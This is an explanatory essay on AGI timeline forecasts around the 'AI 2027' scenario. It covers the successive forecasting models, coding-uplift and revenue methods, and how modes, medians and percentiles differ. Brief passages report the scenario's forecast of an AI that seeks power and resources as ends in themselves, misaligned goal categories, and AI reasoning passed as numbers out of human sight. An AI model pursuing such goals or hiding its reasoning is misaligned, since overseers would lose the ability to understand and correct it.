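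This fix added nine months to the time-horizon model's median. Earlier changes, most of them prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, had already added 18 months. The largest of these was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team described this as normal for a young field, and 30% is still a serious possibility. But the original median was 28 months after publication and the corrections added 27, so the mistakes had roughly halved the median wait.

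titotal's broader complaint was that the models had too many assumed numbers for the amount of data. Several quite different curves fit METR's measurements about equally well, and the assumed ceiling on RE-Bench scores came from judgement rather than from the data. The team agreed about the curves and dropped RE-Bench from its next model. It defended the use of judgement on the grounds that people have to make decisions that depend on AGI's arrival anyway, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right for someone who already has to guess. It is less persuasive as a reason for anyone else to adopt the resulting dates.

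### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and colleagues released in December 2025, replaced both April models. It measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. At each step, human researchers, AI coders and computing power for experiments together produce better software. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding, and the cycle repeats. The time horizon depends on effective compute rather than the date, so a slowdown in chip production or hiring also slows its growth.

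In the model, an automated coder (AC) arrives when effective compute is high enough to reach the time horizon that the user thinks an AC needs. After that, the model tracks research taste as a separate skill, because an AI company with unlimited coders would still have limited computing power for experiments and would need to choose them well.

The new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April models did, mostly because it gives AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. The team said these changes to the model had affected its views more than the new evidence had.

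The AI Futures Model kept the superexponential curve, and in the median case each doubling of the time horizon now takes 8% less effective compute than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and reports that changing the size of this reduction alone could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Its author, Thomas Kwa, thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the right value. titotal's objection to the curve therefore applies to the new model whenever it relies on time horizons.

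Another weak point is the threshold, the time horizon an automated coder (AC) would need. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the AC's forecast arrival forward by about six months if growth is exponential. By August the team was saying it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

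An AI's measured time horizon could keep growing while a company still needs its engineers. The horizon comes from tasks that METR can set and score, and an AI might complete very long tasks of that kind but still need a person to work out what a colleague's vague request meant. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman, because someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does ten years of it in total. This would be convincing if the tasks were a fair sample of the job.

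Kwa's own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It tracks the share of AI research work that AI can do, which he put at between a quarter and a half in January 2026. If AI does half the work almost instantly, people have the other half left and the work goes twice as fast, while if AI does 99%, the work goes 100 times as fast. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. The median date for the share to reach 99% is mid-2032.

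Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His distribution is narrow partly because he used ranges with fixed upper and lower limits instead of lognormal distributions, and did not model the possibility of a stall. He spent about 15 hours on the work and advises against putting much weight on the exact dates. He also doubts that the model can be tested on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

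### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a way of dating the AC that does not need a time horizon either. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus one. The team assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

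Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at present and 20x at AC, with a doubling time of 5 months. The part due to AI, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, and the evidence on that conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April 2026 survey, which Kokotajlo thought was probably too high. If the staff were right, the part due to AI, which is the uplift minus 1, would only have to grow from 3 to 19. That takes log₂(19/3), or about 2.7 doublings, so the AC would arrive after 13 months, in September 2027. The table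 gives the number of months from August 2026 for other combinations, all assuming 20x at AC.

| Uplift now | Doubling time 3.5 months | Doubling time 5 months | Doubling time 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 27 |

The dates run from May 2027 to early 2032, and the table does not even include the lowest figure from METR's study.

The doubling time comes mostly from the same staff surveys. Anthropic employees reported going from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, the level will be wrong but the doubling time will be right.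 If they have become more enthusiastic as well as more productive, the surveys will also overstate how fast the benefit is growing.

The method clearly improves on time horizons in that its date depends less on the threshold. The full AI Futures Model suggests a threshold of 32x at AC rather than 20x, and using that figure adds only three and a half months to Kokotajlo's date. In the April 2025 model, the two ends of Lifland's range for the required horizon were almost 14 doublings apart, or more than five years at 4.5 months per doubling. The assumption about acceleration also matters less, because growth in the full model is close to exponential until AI approaches complete automation, when the doubling time shortens.

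The team's third method uses revenue. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues described a crude version, which started from leading AI companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion and assumed it would keep growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The August version relates the leading company's revenue to a general index of AI capability and extends that relationship to the revenue an AC might bring in. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and nobody knows how much revenue an AC would bring in.

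All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and all three use the same account of how computing power and research produce progress. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, though Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his.

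Each author then combines the three methods, giving most weight to uplift, and adjusts the result by hand. The resulting distributions still have a long tail. Lifland's final distribution for the AC, as of August 2026, had its 10th percentile in June 2027, its median in January 2030 and its 90th percentile in October 2070. titotal's complaint about assumed numbers also still applies, although the most troublesome assumption is now the present level of uplift, which better studies could measure, instead of a threshold that nobody can observe yet.

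### A model without a trend

In all of these models, the chance of arrival in a given year is tiny while AI is far from the threshold and rises as AI gets close, which produces the hump in the distribution. Davidson's semi-informative priors model has no threshold. It starts from the number of years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, and its distribution looks quite different.

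The simplest version, Laplace's rule with a start in 1956, shows the shape most clearly. The chance that AGI has still not arrived *k* years after the end of 2021 is 66/(66 + *k*). This falls to a half when *k* is 66, so the median is 2087. The 10th percentile is in 2029 and the 90th is in 2615. The probability for a single year starts at 1.5% for 2022 and declines slowly, to 1.2% for 2031. The most likely year is therefore always the next one, as it is with a fixed hazard.

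Davidson's lower starting value makes the early years less likely but doesn't change this shape as long as each trial is a year. If each trial is instead an increase in computing power, a period of rapid growth contains more trials and so gets more of the probability. Even so, Davidson's calculation doesn't take AI's current abilities into account. If coding uplift went from 2x to 10x in a year, the August 2026 method would put the AC only a few months away, while Davidson's calculation would count another year without AGI and lower the chance for the next one.

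## Reading the most likely year from a distribution

A simulation produces thousands of possible arrival dates. To find the most likely year, the forecaster chooses one milestone, divides time into bins, adds up the probability in each bin and picks the bin with the largest total. If the bins are calendar years, that bin is the modal year. The result depends on the choice of bins as well as on the forecaster's beliefs, and for some distributions it is almost uninformative.

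### A worked example

In an invented example, a forecaster at the start of April 2025 gives the wait for some milestone a lognormal distribution with a median of 3.25 years. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, σ (sigma), of 0.8. The wait therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of the median, or between roughly 1.5 and 7.2 years. The distribution assumes that the milestone will eventually arrive.

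| Year | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 19% | 22% |
| 2027 | 20% | 42% |
| 2028 | 15% | 57% |
| 2029 | 11% | 68% |
| 2030 | 8% | 76% |
| 2031–2034 | 15% | 92% |
| After 2034 | 8% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027, with 20%. Two short formulas give the density peak, which is the moment at which the distribution is highest, and the mean:

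density peak = median × exp(−σ²) = 3.25 × 0.527 ≈ 1.71 years

mean = median × exp(σ²/2) = 3.25 × 1.377 ≈ 4.48 years

With April 2025 as the starting point, the density peaks in December 2026, the median is at the start of July 2028 and the mean is in September 2029. So the forecaster could give 2026, 2027, 2028 or 2029 as the arrival year from the same distribution.

The density peaks at the very end of 2026, but 2027 is the most likely year because it contains slightly more total probability. The density climbs steeply during 2026, from 59% of its maximum in January, and then falls more slowly, to 84% at the end of 2027.

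The first formula also implies that if this forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, the density peak moves earlier. Raising σ from 0.8 to 1.2 moves the peak to around the beginning of January 2026, makes 2026 the modal year, and moves the mean to late 2031. Someone who heard only the modal year would think the forecaster now expected faster progress, when only the forecaster's confidence had changed.

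The real models show a similar separation. When Lifland revised his two models of the superhuman coder (SC) in May 2025, he added the modal years to the forecast he had published with Jurkovic. The table gives their figures.

| Lifland's model | Median for the SC | Modal year |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | August 2027 | 2026 |
| Time horizons, May 2025 | February 2029 | 2027 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 |
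| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | 2027 and 2028 about equal |

In each row the median falls at least a year after the modal year begins, and in the last row it is two or three years later. The simpler model's original modal year was 2026, a year before the SC appears in the scenario. The revision moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model by 15 months but only made 2028 as likely as 2027, so a reader who followed the modal year alone would have noticed little of the correction.

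### How bin width changes the answer

The modal year depends on where calendar years start and end, which has no special connection to AI. In the invented example, the most likely quarter is the last one of 2026, although the most likely year is 2027. Among half-years, the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027 are practically tied at 10.3% each. Together they have more probability than any calendar year, so a forecaster who counted years from July to June would name 2026–27.

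Grouping years into longer bins can change the most likely date by several years. Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought divides Kokotajlo's published distribution into US presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that AI matching top experts arrives during the current term, 35% for the next one, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The distribution peaks in 2028, during the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, which starts in January 2029. That term has a higher total because it covers four full years, while less than three years of the current term remained when the essay came out.

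Bins of unequal width can also make the wrong period look most likely. Surveys and tables often use single years for the near future and longer periods after that. If the invented forecaster gave single years up to 2030 and then one bin for 2031–2040, that bin would hold 21%, more than 2027 has, even though 2027 would still be the most likely single year. Dividing each bin's total by the number of years it covers corrects for this, since 21% over ten years is about 2% a year.

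When the distribution comes from a simulation, very narrow bins can hold too few runs to identify the peak reliably. Lifland used 5,000 runs to measure the effect of each of his May changes. In a simulation of that size, the most likely month in the invented example would contain about 88 runs. Chance would typically move that count up or down by about nine, while the true differences among the months around the peak are only one or two runs, so the simulation's most likely month would be close to random.

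Sampling noise can affect even the ranking of calendar years. In the example, the true probabilities of 2026 and 2027 differ by 1.2 percentage points, and a simulation with 5,000 runs would rank them in the wrong order about one time in eleven. More runs would fix this, but if two years are so close that their ranking depends on the number of runs, the forecaster probably does better to name both, as Lifland did in the last row of his table.

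### Two peaks, a constant chance and "never"

Suppose a forecaster gives present methods a 40% chance of being good enough to produce AGI and, if they are, expects it around mid-2028, with a standard deviation of one year. If someone first has to discover a new method, the forecaster expects AGI around mid-2040, with a standard deviation of five years. The resulting distribution has two peaks. The year 2028 gets about 16% of the probability and 2040 gets about 5%, because the later possibility is spread over many more years. The median is in 2035.

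The modal year is 2028, even though this forecaster thinks that present methods will probably fail. The early peak is higher because it is narrow. If confidence in present methods drops to 17%, the modal year is still 2028, but at 16% it jumps to 2040, while the median moves by only about a month. A change of mind too small for most people to notice in themselves can therefore move their most likely date by twelve years.

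With a constant yearly chance there is no hump at all, and on 1 January the modal year is always the one just beginning. At 5% a year the median is in the fourteenth year, since the chance of still having no AGI is 51% after thirteen years and 49% after fourteen. A forecaster who believed this would name the current year every January and would be wrong, on average, nineteen times out of twenty. (By the last week of January the *next* calendar year would be ahead, because too little of the current one would be left.)

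The mode would be the same if the yearly chance were 0.5%, but the median would then be in the 139th year. So if the yearly chance is constant, the modal year is the same however likely AGI is. The modal year is almost as uninformative in Davidson's model. One version in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts with a 1-in-300 chance of AGI in the first year of research, counts from 1956 and gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. At the start of 2021, the most likely year in this version was 2021, with a chance of 1 in 364, but the median works out at about 2383.

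If the lognormal forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, every probability in the table shrinks by a tenth. The modal year is still 2027, now with 18%, and the median moves from July 2028 to November 2028. The distribution no longer has a mean. If the chance of "never" rose above 50%, it would have no median either, but the modal year would still be 2027.

Forecasts often don't specify how probability is spread over distant years. Epoch AI summarises an older forecast based on the computation that nature needed to produce intelligence. That forecast gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 and a median of 2052, but its 90th percentile is only "after 2100". Whether the remaining 22% means 2110 or never would greatly change a mean but doesn't affect the median. Davidson explicitly includes "never", with a starting probability of 10% in his central case. In that case, the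 chance of AGI by 2100 is only 20%, so the forecast has no median in this century.

The Forecasting Research Institute handles the far end of the distribution by asking two questions. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it does. A person who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. That person's overall median would be the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That year can't be calculated from the two published numbers.

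For a panel even the 40% is unreliable, because the two medians can come from different experts, as in this invented panel of three.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Expert B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert C | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Panel median | 80% | 50% | 15% |

The panel's medians are 80% and 50%, the same as the institute's, and their product is 40%. But the median of the experts' individual probabilities of AGI by 2050 is 15%. On another panel with the same two medians, it could be above 40%. Finding the correct figure requires multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

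### The date with every input at its median

Forecasters who use a model can also set every input to its median value, run the model once and report the resulting date. This date is neither a mode nor a median. Lifland and colleagues call it the "arrival date with median parameters" and warn that it sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulations. Newspapers confused this date, among other numbers, with the team's most likely year.

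A small example shows why the two can differ. Suppose AGI requires two successive steps, each equally likely to take one, two or four years. The median for each step is two years, so the model with median inputs gives a total of four years. The nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8 years, so the median total is five years. This is longer than the sum of the medians because a slow step takes two years more than its median, while a fast one takes only one year less.

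The same should happen in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Before any adjustment for AI speeding up research, the median of many simulated totals would be longer than 42 months, the sum of Lifland's median gaps.

The size of the difference depends on the model's formula. If the wait is the product of two independent lognormal quantities, its median is exactly the product of their medians. Models that mostly multiply their inputs may therefore show little difference, but it can be large in models that add quantities or behave differently past a threshold.

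Some inputs have no sensible median. If Lifland's three growth trends in the April 2025 time-horizon model are ordered from fastest (45% probability) to slowest (10%), the median is steady growth. A run with median inputs would therefore have no built-in acceleration, even though almost half of the simulations did and acceleration was among the most important factors in the model.

This date is still worth publishing because a reader can check it by hand, which is much harder with thousands of simulated runs. The uplift formula from August 2026 needs only three inputs, and with Kokotajlo's median for each, it gives May 2028 for the automated coder. But a single run doesn't produce a probability, so May 2028 is not necessarily the date by which Kokotajlo gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving.

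### Which number to report

The best date to name depends on what it costs to be wrong. The table applies four possible rules to the lognormal example.

| Cost of a wrong date | Best date to name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every year except the right one | Modal year | 2027 |
| Proportional to the size of the miss | Median | July 2028 |
| Proportional to the square of the miss | Mean | September 2029 |
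| Nine times as much per month if AGI comes before the named date as if it comes after | 10th percentile | June 2026 |

The modal year is the best guess in an office sweepstake, where a person wins only by naming the exact year. In the example, a guess of 2027 has a 20% chance of winning and a guess of 2028 has a 15% chance. A guess loses whether it is one year out or fifty, so the player can ignore the tail.

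If the size of the miss matters, the player should name the median. Moving the named date a month later reduces the miss by a month if AGI comes after it, and increases the miss by a month if AGI comes before. Moving it later therefore reduces the average miss until the date reaches the median, where the two cases are equally likely. The advantage over the mode can be small, though, when there is so much uncertainty that any single date is a bad guess. In the example, naming the median, the start of July 2028, gives an average miss of 2.6 years, and naming the mode, the middle of 2027, adds about two months.

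Preparation is different because being late is usually worse than being early. Suppose each month without a safeguard after AGI arrives is nine times as bad as each month the safeguard is ready too soon. Delaying the safeguard by a month is then worthwhile only if AGI has less than a 10% chance of arriving before the planned date. In the example, the safeguard should be ready around the start of June 2026, two years before the median. The factor of nine is also invented, but a planner who thinks lateness is worse than earliness needs some percentile below 50, which neither the mode nor the median provides.

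Ord argues that although the next presidential term is the most likely one for AGI to arrive in under Kokotajlo's distribution, planning only for that term would be a mistake because it would rule out preparing for an earlier arrival. Ord's own median is 2038, yet in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin he couldn't rule out AGI arriving within nine months.

One commenter on Forethought's essay goes further and thinks most people should concentrate on early dates. This commenter gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance of arriving in under two and a half years and 50% in under five. The commenter also argues that early arrival is more dangerous, and that work aimed at it tends to stay useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AGI comes early. Ord agrees that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival, but he suspects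 that some AI safety professionals already go beyond hedging and are betting on it. He thinks writing a book can still be worthwhile, because a book takes about five years to have an effect and he sees only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time.

The two disagree partly about the probabilities and partly about the costs. A single most likely year would help to settle neither question.

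A range shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single date such as "2028" does not, but it may be too wide to be of much use. Another commenter points out that the 80% interval for artificial superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195 in Kokotajlo's forecast and from 2028 to 2165 in Lifland's. Most of that width comes from the right tail, which depends on assumptions that nobody can check for decades.

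### Whether 2027 was a fair choice

The dispute over the title of *AI 2027* is about which of these numbers a public scenario should use. A reader in the same discussion thought the scenario should have used 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's, and found the choice of the most likely year "a bit disingenuous". The reader worried that if 2027 passes without AGI, people will dismiss the authors as always wrong and miss the point of the warning.

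Forecasters may hope that people will take a named year as a median, but Ord thinks most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". The lognormal forecaster, who named 2027, would have put the probability of those complaints at 58%.

One of the scenario's authors replied that naming the mode is fine as long as the year lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about the choice. The author explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, since giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee, and that his median moved past 2027 only when the draft was nearly finished. On AXRP, Lifland says that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, and that basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

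The percentile condition rules out extreme years but permits many others. The lognormal forecaster could satisfy it with any date from about September 2026 to September 2032. Whether a year passes also depends on whose distribution is used. Kokotajlo's 2027 would pass if it was at about the 20th percentile, as Alexander's description of the story suggests. The FutureSearch forecasters had their 10th percentile for the SC in 2027 and their median in 2033, so *AI 2027*'s year was near the edge of what they considered likely, though *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which presents their view, still calls it "conceivable".

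Openness is the harder condition to meet. The authors explained their uncertainty at launch, so someone who read the scenario and its notes has little cause to feel misled. But many more people see a title than read its explanation, and this title gives 2027 without a percentile. Someone who saw only the title, or a news story about it, would naturally have taken 2027 to be the year by which the authors expected AGI.

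Another commenter suggested that if something dangerous might happen much sooner than people think, it is prudent to warn about the early date even when its probability is below 50%. This is a respectable reason, and planners use the 10th percentile for the same reason. But it supports naming an *early* year rather than the most likely one, and the two coincide in *AI 2027* only because the distribution leans so far toward early years. The author who defended the choice gave some weight to the point that things could get crazy very soon, but said that how well the title would spread was not an explicit consideration.

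Several people in the discussion suggested better ways to present forecasts to the public. One proposed reporting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do with students' test scores. The lognormal forecaster would then say that the milestone has an even chance of arriving between February 2027 and October 2030, with a median of mid-2028. The reader who had objected to the title thought that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. For ordinary conversation, Ord suggested leaving out the most likely year and saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

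## Why the most likely steps do not give the most likely date

A scenario's author decides what happens at each step and how long it takes. If the author chooses the most likely length for every step, the final date will usually be too early. Critics have made this objection to *AI 2027*. The objection is mathematically sound, but it applies only partly to the year in the scenario's title.

### Writing one period at a time

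Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and started again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. The first one they finished became the "race" ending, and they added the "slowdown" branch to show a more hopeful outcome as well. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

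The scenario's overall pace came instead from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. As Lifland recalled on AXRP, Kokotajlo thought in 2024 that AI was already very good at most things except long projects, in which it must notice its own mistakes and change its approach. He thought companies had done little training aimed at this weakness, and that a few more factors of ten might be enough to fix it. He also knew of no benchmark that was on trend to reach its maximum score later than 2027. These reasons for expecting AGI around a certain date don't depend on how long each episode in a story lasts.

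Lifland says the team aimed to make the scenario as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives other people specific claims to disagree with. The team accepted that many of the scenario's details would be wrong.

A writer who picks the most likely event every time also ends up with too few surprises. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so the writer leaves it out every time and describes 33 months without one, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. If the months are independent, the chance of 33 such months in a row is 0.97³³, or 37%. Lifland says the team tried to avoid this problem but should probably have included more "crazy" events. However, critics could then have pointed to any one of them as absurdly unlikely.

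### Adding up the most likely times

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published the same month as the scenario, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A war over Taiwan or a strict new law could delay AI by more than any lucky breakthrough could speed it up. Harms called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and predicted that people would later say it was too fast.

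A commenter made the point more precisely under *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compared the scenario with the first six months of events. The commenter had heard Kokotajlo explain "mode" as the result of repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. The commenter argued that with steps like these, this procedure gives too early a date, because a step can take far longer than expected but can't take less than zero time.

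An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose AGI requires three steps, one after another, and the length of each is independent of the others. Each follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, with a shape of 2 and a scale of half a year. The density for a length of *t* years is

f(t) = 4t × exp(−2t)

This density is highest at half a year, while the average length is one year. A step can be at most six months shorter than its most likely length, but it has a 20% chance of being more than a year longer.

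Independent gamma distributions with the same scale are easy to add, because the total is another gamma distribution whose shape is the sum of their shapes. The three steps together therefore have a shape of 6 and a scale of half a year. Two formulas give the mode and the mean:

mode = (shape − 1) × scale

mean = shape × scale

The mode of the total time is (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 years. Adding the modes of the three steps gives only 3 × (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5 years, because this subtracts 1 three times instead of once.

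| | One step | Three separate values added | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Median | 0.84 years | 2.52 years | 2.84 years |
| Mean | 1 year | 3 years | 3 years |

If the first step starts in January 2025, a forecaster who adds the most likely durations of the three steps will predict mid-2026. But the chance of finishing all three by then is only 8%. The chance of finishing in 2026 is 20%, compared with 34% in 2027.

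Breaking the story into smaller steps makes the error worse. Suppose the forecaster divides the same work into 30 steps, each with a gamma distribution of shape 2, and the total still averages three years. The steps' modes still add up to 1.5 years, but the mode of the total rises to 2.95 years. The chance of finishing within 1.5 years falls to about one in a million.

In the table, only the means add up exactly. The medians also fall short, as in the earlier two-step example, but by less than the modes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Harms's essay, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, pointed out that the time between two median dates in a forecast is not the median time between the events. In the two-step example, the median finishing dates for the first and second steps are 0.84 and 1.84 years after the start. These dates are a year apart, although the second step has a median length of only 0.84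 years. Lifland and colleagues later explained that, in April 2025, Lifland had added a year to his median for the superhuman coder (SC) to get his median for AI that matches top experts. This doesn't show that he gave the second stage an even chance of taking less than a year.

### Steps that speed up together

The error depends on the steps being at least partly independent. Suppose instead that one hidden factor, such as how hard AGI is to build, stretches or shrinks all three steps in the same proportion, so that if the first takes twice its most likely time, the others do too. The total is then always three times the length of the first step, so its mode is three times 0.5, or 1.5 years, which is also the sum of the three modes.

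Even so, 1.5 years would be a poor figure to plan around. The total has a 74% chance of being longer, and its 90th percentile is 5.8 years, compared with 4.6 when the steps are independent. Fast steps no longer offset slow ones, because a slow first step means that the later steps are slow too.

Real steps are likely to fall between these extremes. For example, if the first two steps always take the same time as each other but the third is independent, the mode of the total is about 2.15 years.

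Lifland thinks the main stages are correlated. On AXRP, he says that the time until AI can do all coding and the time from there to superintelligence both depend on how much progress a given amount of computing power and research produces. If full coding automation comes within a year, it took less of both than many people feared, and the next stage should probably take less as well. It is therefore reasonable for a scenario with an early SC to have a fast takeoff. But the correlation can't be perfect, because a war or a new law might affect only one stage.

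### How Lifland answered

In the LessWrong discussion, Lifland replied that by "mode" he had meant only the most likely year for the SC to arrive. The team had not found this year by adding up the most likely length of each step. He said that most of the authors' modes were around 2027 or 2028 when the scenario came out.

The published models support him. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's modal year of 2027 came from the totals of complete simulated runs, which included long delays. The objection therefore doesn't show that 2027 was too early, although the errors the team later corrected in the model may well show that.

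It is harder to be sure about Kokotajlo's own view, which set the date before these models existed. His stated reasons were about the whole path to AGI, but people often judge how long something will take by imagining how it will go. If he did this in 2024, the planning fallacy could have affected his median before anyone wrote the story, but there is no way to check.

The objection also applies in part to the later part of the scenario. The team used its takeoff forecast to help space the milestones after the SC. If the team gave each interval its most likely length, the date for superintelligence would tend to be too early even if the SC arrived in the right year, though the correlation Lifland describes would reduce the error.

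### Most likely among which options?

Lifland also said that "most likely" isn't well defined for most of the scenario's plot choices. Forecasters can at least group dates by calendar year, but for an event such as an AI developing a particular goal, which outcome is most likely depends on how they group the possibilities.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sorts the goals that an advanced AI might develop into six groups: the goals in its written instructions; the goals its developers intended; a distorted version of either; high scores in training for their own sake; things that helped it get high scores, such as knowledge and power; and everything else. The team had to choose one answer for the scenario, and they chose an AI that seeks things like power and resources as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

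The way outcomes are grouped can change which one a scenario follows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the AI has the goals its developers wanted, and a 15% chance to each of five kinds of misalignment. On a list of all six, the good outcome is the most likely. But if the forecaster first asks whether the AI is misaligned, the more likely answer is yes, at 75%, and the story continues with one of the 15% goals. According to Lifland, the team made the broad choice first and then picked one of the most likely specific goals.

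Delays raise the same difficulty. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one reader objected that even the most likely story of a three-year period should include something going wrong. Another replied that the chance of some obstacle might be 80%, but split among eight obstacles with a 10% chance each, so that "no obstacle", at 20%, would be more likely than any one of them. If the forecaster groups all eight together, the most likely story includes an obstacle, but the writer still has to choose which one.

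The team sometimes grouped possibilities in this way. Lifland explained that if it had included only the new algorithms that would probably arrive in a given month, it might never have included any. Instead, it assumed that some important ones would arrive before the SC and chose those it thought most likely. One of these lets an AI pass its thoughts to itself as long lists of numbers instead of words, and another lets many copies of the AI store such thoughts in a shared memory. Lifland thought each was less than 50% likely to arrive that soon, and much less likely to arrive in the month the scenario gives.

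### The most likely path can be untypical

Another commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* used an image made of random pixels to explain the general problem. Each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely image is completely black, because each pixel is more likely to be black than white. Yet almost every image produced this way is about 49% white.

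With 10,000 pixels, about 95% of images have between 4,800 and 5,000 white pixels. The all-black image is roughly 10⁸⁵ times as likely as any particular image with 4,900 white pixels. But there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ different images with 4,900 white pixels, so together they are far more likely than the all-black image.

If a black pixel is a step that finishes on time and a white pixel is one that finishes late, the black image is a project with no delays. This is the most likely exact sequence of events, but a forecaster who expected it would almost certainly be wrong. The same is true of the three steps in the gamma example. Their most likely combination of lengths is half a year each, or 1.5 years in total, but so many combinations add up to about 2.5 years that 2.5 years is the most likely total.

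The commenter's remedy, taken from physics, is to decide which quantity matters and find its most likely value. Physicists predict the pressure of a box of gas without trying to predict the position of every particle. A forecaster could likewise estimate how many breakthroughs there will be by a certain date, or when the SC will arrive, without specifying every step on the way.

Choosing the most likely option at each step may not even produce the most likely path. Suppose a government is 60% likely to regulate AI and 40% likely to leave it alone. If it regulates, the law could take ten equally likely forms. If it doesn't, one company has a 90% chance of taking the lead. A writer going step by step picks regulation and then one of the ten laws, a path with a 6% probability. The path without regulation in which that company leads has a 36% probability.

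### What to infer from the date and the details

The date of *AI 2027* is evidence of which year its lead author thought AGI was most likely to arrive. The team didn't get that year from the story, so the story's smoothness is not a reason to move it later. But a reader who builds their own forecast by imagining one step after another should expect the result to be too early, probably by more if the steps are many and unrelated.

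The details need more caution. Lifland says that the team tried to give its most likely view on broad questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. The specific answers beneath them are often guesses that the team thought would probably be wrong. When they announced the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that it would "rhyme with reality", which is about as much as can be expected of a story this detailed. If the first powerful AI wants something other than power and resources, that would be only weak evidence against the team's judgement; it would be much stronger evidence if the AI were reliably aligned without much effort.

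The slowdown ending is a different kind of forecast, because the authors assumed success and asked what it would look like. They had tried to write a version in which humanity slows down for long enough to be confident that its AI is safe, but they couldn't make the politics believable. In the published version, a delay of a few months is enough, which takes some luck. They thought the race ending was more likely.

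The scenario's intermediate dates are conditional too. Lifland called the trajectory the team's best guess given that AGI arrives when it does in the scenario. Someone who expects AGI later can agree that 2026 would look like this if AGI were to arrive in 2027, and still expect actual progress in 2026 to be slower. Lifland, whose own median was 2031, probably held both views when the scenario came out.

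## What a single outcome can say about a forecast

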